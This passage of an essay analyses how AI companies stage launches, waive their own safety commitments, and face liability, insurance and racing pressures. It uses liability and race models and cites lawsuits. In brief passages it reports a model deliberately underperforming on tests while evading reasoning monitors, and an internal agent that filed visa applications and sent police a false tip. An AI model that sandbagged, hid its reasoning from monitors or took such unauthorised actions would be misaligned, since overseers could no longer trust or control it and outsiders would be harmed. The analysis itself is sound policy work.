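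Researchers welcomed OpenAI's decision to halt the rollout. Fazl Barez of the University of Oxford called it "great news" and said that such choices should not depend only on a company's voluntary process. Andrea Baronchelli of City St George's, University of London, compared the model to a car whose brakes sometimes fail. In Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out*, he added that OpenAI had not released enough information to show how likely the model was to cause harm. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether OpenAI applied a strict safety standard or the model was unusually unsafe.

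OpenAI launched Dots the same week. Its internal Safety Advisory Group made a recommendation, and the company's leaders decided that the safeguards were sufficient. Here too, testing before the launch had found problems. People hired to attack the agents found weaknesses in how they handled sensitive information and asked for confirmation, so OpenAI rewrote the rules on when an agent must ask and repeated some of the tests. It launched with other known weaknesses, arguing that exploiting them would take a lot of preparation and usually a user who had given the agent very broad permission. The repairs probably took little work, since they involved written rules and not a new model.

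### Who goes first

OpenAI opened Dots to subscribers on its more expensive plans in September and to those paying $20 a month on December 2, about nine weeks later. Fortune presented the December step as a move in the company's fight with Meta's Muse. Releasing a product by price limits the number of early users and makes sense when computing power is scarce. But it gives people access in order of what they pay, which has no obvious connection with how much the product could harm them. Subscribers on expensive plans may even face more risk if those plans let the agent work longer on more important accounts.

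A company that ordered its rollout by risk might instead first release an agent that only reads, then one that can make changes the user can undo, and only later one that sends messages and spends money. Astra's first stage was closer to this, because it gave organisations that defend computer systems time to find and repair flaws before more people could use the model to look for them.

Early customers also tend to know more than later ones, so a trial with them can understate the risk to everyone else. Suppose a defect harms one expert in 100,000 and one beginner in 1,000. A first group of 10,000 experts would probably see no harm. If the company then releases the product to 10 million people, half of them beginners, it should expect about 5,050 cases. The rule of three would have put the upper limit at about 3,000, because it assumes that later users resemble those in the trial. OpenAI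 acknowledges a similar problem with its own staff. It tested Astra on more than 54,000 coding tasks that employees had given earlier models, and saw about half as many signs of serious misbehaviour as with GPT-5.6 Sol. But it warned that the results are better evidence about use inside the company than outside it.

Choosing the first group at random fixes this for most products, but some failures appear only when nearly everyone has the product. Baronchelli's research found that groups of AI agents can behave in ways that tests of individual agents don't predict, and that group size matters. If 1% of office workers have an agent that negotiates meetings by email, it will mostly deal with people. Once everyone has one, the agents will mostly deal with each other, and the canary release will have shown very little about those interactions.

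Staging also depends on a signal that something is wrong. OpenAI tried its flattering April 2025 update on a small group of users, and they liked it. Astra poses a harder version of this problem because it is better than its predecessor at controlling the written reasoning that OpenAI's monitors check. When testers told it to underperform on a test, it did so without the monitors detecting it. OpenAI saw this mainly when it told the model to evade the monitors, but an automatic rollback can't respond to a failure that the monitors don't detect.

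### Releases that nobody can undo

Rollback is impossible once a company publishes a model's weights, because anyone can copy the files and run them on their own computers. In July 2025, OpenAI postponed its first such release since GPT-2 to run more safety tests. Its research head, Aidan Clark, wrote that "this one can't be deprecated," as quoted in The Decoder's *OpenAI delays release of open-weight model indefinitely over safety concerns* (2025). Altman gave the same reason, according to the OECD's *OpenAI Delays Release of Open-Source AI Model Over Safety Concerns* (2025). OpenAI published the weights in early August, a few weeks later than planned.

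A company can still partly stage the release of an open-weight model by first offering it through its own service, where the company can monitor use and withdraw the model, or by publishing smaller versions first, as OpenAI did with GPT-2. But strangers can retrain published weights and remove the safeguards, so a trial of the original model doesn't show what they will do with it. The company therefore has to complete all the checks that matter before publication, including testing what a determined person could turn the model into.

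### Companies that waive their own gates

The Preparedness Framework is OpenAI's own policy, so the company that stands to lose from a delay also decides whether it is necessary. Anthropic had committed to pausing the training of a powerful model if its abilities outgrew the company's power to control them, but withdrew that commitment in February 2026. Anthropic argued in its new policy that if one developer paused while others carried on without strong safeguards, the result could be "a world that is less safe", as Axios reported. This may well be true, but Hoffman and Yeh make the same argument for not stopping to fix things, except that their concern is market share rather than safety. A company can use the argument to waive almost any gate as long as it has a less careful rival.

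*Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency* (Karnofsky, 2024) gives a reason not to treat every revision as a betrayal. Karnofsky compares these policies to minimum viable products and wants companies to release them early and improve them, because waiting for mature standards could take decades. He disclosed that he is married to Anthropic's president. His argument works well for a company that moves a threshold after learning that its test measured the wrong thing. Anthropic, however, said it dropped the pause because of what competitors might do, a reason it could just as easily have given if the danger had grown.

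OpenAI's record in 2026 is better than this suggests, since it delayed one model and held back another within two months. Its August pause came days after Anthropic insisted that its own safeguards were strong enough to continue, and both companies were preparing to sell shares to the public, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). But OpenAI acted after a public break-in, when it already had a strong product finished or on sale. Nobody has yet seen it hold back a release for long while losing customers to a rival.

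One of CrowdStrike's repairs avoids this weakness by letting customers choose when and where to accept the small files that used to arrive automatically. CrowdStrike can't bypass that choice to save time. A large business could ask an AI supplier for the same right and stay on an older version until its own staff have tested the new one. Someone with a $20 subscription has much less say, because the supplier usually decides which versions are available and when they change.

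## Who pays when a known defect causes harm

Much of the harm from a faulty product falls on users and bystanders, so growth-first reasoning gives the right answer for society only when the company's own losses are close to society's total losses.

### When shipping is the right decision

Suppose that repairing a defect before launch would cost a company $200 million in lost business. The delay would prevent $500 million of expected harm, of which the company would otherwise pay 20%, or $100 million. The company ships with the defect, because waiting would cost it $200 million and save it only $100 million. Waiting would be better for society, because it would prevent $500 million of harm at a cost of $200 million.

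That comparison leaves out what users lose while they wait. If the delay also costs them $300 million in benefits, waiting costs $500 million in total, as much as the harm it prevents. If users would lose more than $300 million, shipping is right for society too.

| | The company | Society, if users lose nothing by waiting | Society, if users lose $400 million by waiting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of waiting | $200 million | $200 million | $600 million |
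| Harm that waiting prevents | $100 million | $500 million | $500 million |
| Better choice | Ship | Wait | Ship |

The $300 million threshold assumes that all of the company's lost business is a loss to society, but some of it may go to rivals. If rivals with similar products gain $150 million of the $200 million, society loses only $50 million, and users would have to lose $450 million from a delay before shipping was right. They would probably lose less, too, because they could use a rival's product while they waited. The social case for shipping is therefore weakest when several companies are about to launch similar products, which is when Hoffman and Yeh think speed matters most.

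Making the company pay a larger share of the harm discourages it from going ahead too soon but can also make it wait too long. At any share above 40%, the company would wait, which is right if users lose little from the delay. But if users would lose $400 million, a company liable for all the harm would still wait unless it could charge them for most of the benefit. No single share works in both cases, because liability changes what a company pays for harm but not what it earns by helping people.

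### A company can't pay more than it owns

The company may pay only a small share of the harm because victims don't sue, a court divides the blame, or the company has too few assets to cover the damage. Suppose the $500 million of expected harm is a 10% chance of a $5 billion disaster. A company with $1 billion in assets can pay at most $1 billion, so its expected payment is $100 million even if it is legally responsible for all the harm.

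Lawyers call someone who can't pay all they owe judgment-proof. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) analyses the incentives this creates. A person with $30,000 has the same reason to avoid a $100,000 liability as a $30,000 one. In the model, an accident causes a loss *L*, and spending *x* on care reduces its probability, *p*(*x*). The best level of care for society minimises *x* + *p*(*x*)*L*. A company with assets *y* smaller than *L*, if it cares only about its average result, minimises *x* + *p*(*x*)*y* and so takes less care. It may also enter a business it should stay out of. Shavell's example is an electric utility with $100 million in assets that builds a nuclear plant capable of causing billions of dollars in losses.

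The legal rule also matters. Under strict liability, a company pays for any harm it causes, however careful it was. Under negligence, it pays only if it took less care than it should have. Suppose a $4 million repair would cut the chance of a $500 million accident from 10% to 5%, and a court would accept the repair as sufficient care. The repair would reduce the expected harm to society by $25 million. It would halve the company's expected payout under strict liability and eliminate it under negligence.

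| Company's assets | Saving from the repair under strict liability | Saving from the repair under negligence | When it makes the $4 million repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| $30 million | $1.5 million | $3 million | Under neither rule |
| $50 million | $2.5 million | $5 million | Under negligence only |
| $500 million | $25 million | $50 million | Under both |

Shavell concludes that the problem is less severe under negligence for this reason. But under negligence, victims of an accident that happens despite the repair get nothing. Economists disagree about how general the result is. Shavell treats care as effort, not spending, while *On the Judgment Proof Problem* finds that strict liability produces more care than negligence when care costs money, as most software repairs do. The table has only one possible repair, and in that case negligence does better whether care is effort or spending.

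Small companies are the most likely to be judgment-proof, meaning unable to pay the damages they owe, and venture capital makes the problem worse. An investor with shares in 50 start-ups can lose only the money it put into each one, even if one of them does far more damage than it can pay for. Google and Microsoft could pay for almost any chatbot failure so far, though a large enough disaster would exceed any company's assets.

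### Why insurance doesn't fill the gap

Insurance would let a small company pay for a large accident, but the company has little reason to buy it. In Shavell's example, a person with $30,000 in assets faces a possible liability of $100,000. If they insured against the full amount, seven-tenths of the premium would cover losses they would never have had to pay. People with few enough assets therefore buy no insurance.

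When a company does buy insurance, it takes the right amount of care if the insurer can see how careful it is and set the premium accordingly. Otherwise, the policy weakens its reason to be careful. Insurers can easily verify that a power plant has installed a safety device, but they may not be able to tell how well it trains its operators. Similarly, an insurer could confirm that an AI agent asks before it deletes a file, but would find it much harder to judge how seriously testers tried to make the agent misbehave.

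The insurer also has to estimate how often harm will occur. Public incident databases provide no rate to base a premium on, and a company's own record goes out of date when the company changes the model.

Shared models also make start-ups harder to insure, because many products can fail at once. Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 start-ups, each with a 1% chance a year of a $10 million loss. It should expect to pay $100 million a year. If the losses are independent, it will almost never pay more than about $200 million. But if all 1,000 products run on the same model and fail together, it has a 1% chance each year of owing $10 billion. The average payout is the same, but the insurer needs reserves 50 times as large and has to charge for holding them.

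### How careful companies lose races

Even a company that expected to pay for all the harm might hurry if it thought a careless rival would otherwise win. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models this as a race among several teams to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and *μ*, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest capability minus safety wins. Its AI then succeeds with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

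If a team's score is its capability minus its safety, a team with capability 0.5 and safety 0.2 scores 0.3 and beats a team with capability 0.7 and safety 0.6, which scores 0.1. The winner's AI has an 80% chance of causing a disaster.

Teams value their own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* measures the enmity between them. Suppose there are *n* teams and nobody knows how capable any of them is. A team that lowers its safety by a small amount *ε* raises its chance of winning by *ε*/*μ*. Winning in place of a rival with the same safety level *s* is worth *se*, so the team gains *εse*/*μ*. It loses *ε*/*n*, because the extra danger matters only if it wins, which has probability 1/*n*. The gain and loss balance when *s* = *μ*/(*en*). If *μ*/(*en*) is more than 1, every team chooses complete safety.

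| Teams | Enmity | Safety level when *μ* = 1 | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 0.5 | 50% |
| 5 | 1 | 0.2 | 80% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 0% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 60% |

Information can also make the race more dangerous. In the first row, the chance of disaster rises from 50% to 67% if each team learns its own capability, because a team that knows it is weak cuts its precautions to keep up.

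Some of the model's assumptions exaggerate the pressure on a company launching a chatbot. The race has one winner, whereas several chatbot companies can share a market and try again next year. Precautions in the model always slow a team down, but Mozilla released Firefox more often while keeping long test periods. The model also omits courts and customers who leave after an accident. Another assumption understates the pressure, because a disaster in the model is as bad for the winning team as for everyone else, while a company whose chatbot harms some of its users may lose very little. The model shows how teams can make a disaster likely even though they all want to avoid one. Its percentages depend on invented inputs, so they don't estimate the danger of any real race.

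### Anthropic's change of policy

When Anthropic dropped the commitment to pause training from its Responsible Scaling Policy in February 2026, it argued that less careful developers would carry on regardless. According to *AI Safety Findings Keep Losing to Product Timelines* (Voss, 2026), chief science officer Jared Kaplan gave Time magazine a more commercial reason, citing competitive pressure and the flexibility Anthropic needed to remain viable. Only the first reason could justify the change to people outside the company, because it concerns harm to everyone, while Kaplan's concerns harm to Anthropic.

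In the model, the first reason can be correct. Suppose a careful developer could race only by lowering its safety level from 0.9 to 0.6, and its rival's level is 0.3. If the careful developer drops out, the rival wins and the chance of disaster is 70%. If it stays in and wins half the time, the chance falls to 55%. But if the rival responds by cutting its own safety level to zero, the chance returns to 70%, and the careful developer has given up its precautions without reducing the risk.

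Voss concludes that companies can revise voluntary commitments whenever they become commercially inconvenient. Anthropic's conduct at about the same time doesn't entirely fit that conclusion, because it was willing to lose business over some principles. It refused to let the Pentagon use its technology for mass surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, and the government designated it a supply-chain risk and told federal agencies to cut ties. A federal judge ruled the blacklisting unlawful on August 28, although a second case was still pending in mid-September. In late November, Anthropic also delayed training its next AI system after Altman and other rivals publicly supported a slower pace. That fits the model's more hopeful finding that teams take fewer risks when they have less to fear from one another's success.

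### What lawsuits have cost so far

The 2025 verdict against Tesla shows how much a company's share of the cost can vary. In *Benavides v. Tesla*, a federal jury in Miami considered a 2019 crash in which a car using Autopilot, Tesla's driver-assistance system, ran through a junction and hit a parked vehicle. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon, who was standing nearby, and seriously injured her boyfriend. The driver had been reaching for a dropped phone. The jury set compensation at $129 million, held Tesla 33% responsible and added $200 million in punitive damages. Tesla's total came to about $243 million, or 188% of the compensation for the harm. Tesla blamed the driver and said it would appeal.

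A share above 100% should make a company very cautious, but few victims win that much. If one in ten won an award on that scale and the others received nothing, the company's average share would be about 19%.

The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who killed himself in April 2025, sued OpenAI that August. In *Raine v. OpenAI*, they allege that GPT-4o discussed methods of suicide with him and discouraged him from seeking help from his family. OpenAI denied responsibility and said he had misused ChatGPT. Seven more suits followed in November, four of them over suicides. The Raine family also alleges that OpenAI cut short its safety testing to launch GPT-4o before a Google event. If the family can prove this, it would be direct evidence that OpenAI was motivated by speed, but more time to test for catastrophic risks would not have shown how the model responded to a suicidal teenager.

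CNN's *Character.ai files for bankruptcy following lawsuits alleging ties to teen suicides* (2026) reports that Character.AI agreed in January 2026 to settle five cases, including one brought by Megan Garcia, the mother of the 14-year-old who died in Florida. A settlement is not a finding that the company caused the deaths. On October 12 the company filed for bankruptcy with between $50 million and $100 million in assets. Two days later, a coalition of state attorneys general alleged to the court that the company had marketed its product as harmless despite knowing that its chatbots posed serious risks, according to Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026).

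Unsafe chatbots only partly explain Character.AI's bankruptcy. The company said its legal costs contributed, but Koebler (2026) reports in *Character.ai's Bankruptcy Documents Show the Economics of AI Don't Work* that, by its own account, the business was unsustainable even without them. Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026) relays figures from the chief executive's declaration. Computing cost the company $10 million a month in 2025, while its total revenue never exceeded $5.3 million a month. It was still losing $8 million to $9 million a month in August 2026.

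The company's fate shows how quickly the ability to pay can disappear. Investors valued it at $1 billion in 2023. According to *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026), Smirks and Pangs won the consumer app in the December auction with a bid of more than $32 million in cash and other consideration, and Disney won certain other assets, including a licence to some of the company's intellectual property, for $20 million. The cash part of the first bid was $24.7 million, The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026) reports. Together the two bids bring in $44.7 million in cash, less than a fifth of the Tesla verdict.

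Anyone who was harmed but has not settled would have to compete with the company's other creditors for that money. The company has asked to sell its assets "free and clear" of claims, so the buyers could continue the business without taking on its old liabilities (*Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice*, 2026). *Bankrupt Chatbot Startup Looking to Sell Troves of Child Data* (Dupré, 2026) reports that 42 attorneys general moved to block the sale over the privacy of children's data. The company says accounts of users under 18 will not transfer. The court has scheduled a hearing on the sales for December 7 and 8.

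Meta's proposed settlement is much larger, but it concerns social media rather than chatbots. Voss reports that in August 2026 Meta agreed to pay up to $17 billion over ten years to settle claims by 51 attorneys general that it had designed Facebook and Instagram to make children and teenagers use them compulsively. Meta does not have to admit wrongdoing. Separately, leaked documents had shown a year earlier that Meta allowed its chatbots to have "sensual" conversations with children. A similar claim about compulsive use could apply to AI companions, but the settlement does not establish how much a company would pay for harm from AI.

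### Paying without proof of fault

Several proposals in late 2026 would make it easier to hold AI companies responsible. *Strict liability is gaining traction as an idea* (Kahn, 2026) explains that many places already apply strict liability to dangerous animals, so a tiger's owner must pay for injuries even after taking precautions. Support for applying it to AI grew after a series of incidents with agents. One of Anthropic's internal agents tried to fill in visa applications and sent Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved murder. The victims in such cases are outsiders who never agreed to any terms of service. *The Legal Standard of "Strict Liability" Could Help Rein in AI* (The Conversation, 2026) argues that the rule would shift risk from society to the companies seeking revenue.

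The proposals differ in how far they go:

- New Jersey's Assembly Bill A5607 would treat chatbots as consumer products and make providers liable for injuries even if they had taken all reasonable care. A committee was still considering it in mid-November, Giella (2026) reports in *New Jersey bill aims to hold AI chatbots to a higher standard*.
- Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy introduced a bill that would make developers and operators of AI agents criminally and civilly liable for hacking, according to Graham (2026) in *AI firms should be held liable for their models' actions, lawmakers say*.
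- Representative Lori Trahan's draft CLAIM Act would make it easier for third parties to sue developers, as Wu (2026) describes in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*.
- Senate negotiators drafted a bill with a duty of care for AI companies and a government power to block unsafe models. It would also override state AI laws, according to Stan (2026) in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, and so might displace a law like New Jersey's.

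New Jersey's bill is the clearest case of strict liability among these. A duty of care is closer to negligence, since a company can meet it by being careful enough.

Under strict liability, a family suing over a chatbot would not have to prove that the company knew of the defect and left it unfixed to save time, which has been the hardest question to answer about nearly every faulty launch. The family would still have to prove that the chatbot caused the harm, which is difficult when a suicide has many possible causes.

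Kahn names three drawbacks of strict liability. It might not work, and the judgment-proof problem is one reason, at least for start-ups. It might restrict open-source AI, because developers could be liable for models they can no longer withdraw. It might also push AI companies into their customers' businesses, because a company that has to pay for failures in products its customers build may prefer to build those products itself. Strict liability could also make a company too cautious about a product whose benefits go mainly to its users, as in the example where users lose $400 million by waiting.

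Regulators can act without waiting for a victim to sue. In September 2025, the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces the law against unfair and deceptive business practices, ordered seven companies, including OpenAI, Meta and Character.AI, to explain how they tested companion chatbots for harm to children. Patel reported that the FTC had also opened an inquiry into AI risks by October 1, 2026. An inquiry doesn't establish that a company broke the law, and by itself it costs the company little beyond legal fees. But the FTC can demand internal documents, which are the best evidence of why a company launched when it did.

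### Bills that arrive years later

The people responsible for a launch have little reason to delay it if they will be gone before the company pays for any resulting harm. The Tesla verdict came more than six years after the crash. Character.AI's settlements came more than three years after its public launch, by which time both founders had returned to Google. A chief executive who had joined in 2025 to improve the company's reputation for safety left for Disney shortly before the bankruptcy.

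Companies also give less weight to a bill they will pay later. Suppose the company in the first example had to pay for all $500 million of the expected harm, but only after five years. A start-up whose investors expect a return of 25% a year would value that bill at about $164 million today. It would still ship, because delay would cost it $200 million now. If it also thought it had only an even chance of surviving for five years, it would value the bill at about $82 million. A large company that discounts at 10% a year would value it at about $310 million and wait.

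Lawsuits can still change a product after launch, as Character.AI's later restrictions suggest. They may also influence other companies' launches, but this is hard to observe because a company that delays a product for fear of being sued rarely announces it.

A cost can influence the first launch only if the company bears it beforehand. Compulsory insurance would do this because the company would pay a premium in advance. An insurer that could inspect the company's tests might also charge less for better ones. The law could also require companies to hold minimum assets. Shavell (2005) examines such requirements as a response to people who take up harmful activities too often because they can't pay for the damage. Either rule would be difficult to set while nobody can estimate the harm reliably. A minimum of $50 million would exclude both a reckless start-up with $10 million and a careful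 one with the same assets and a safer product.
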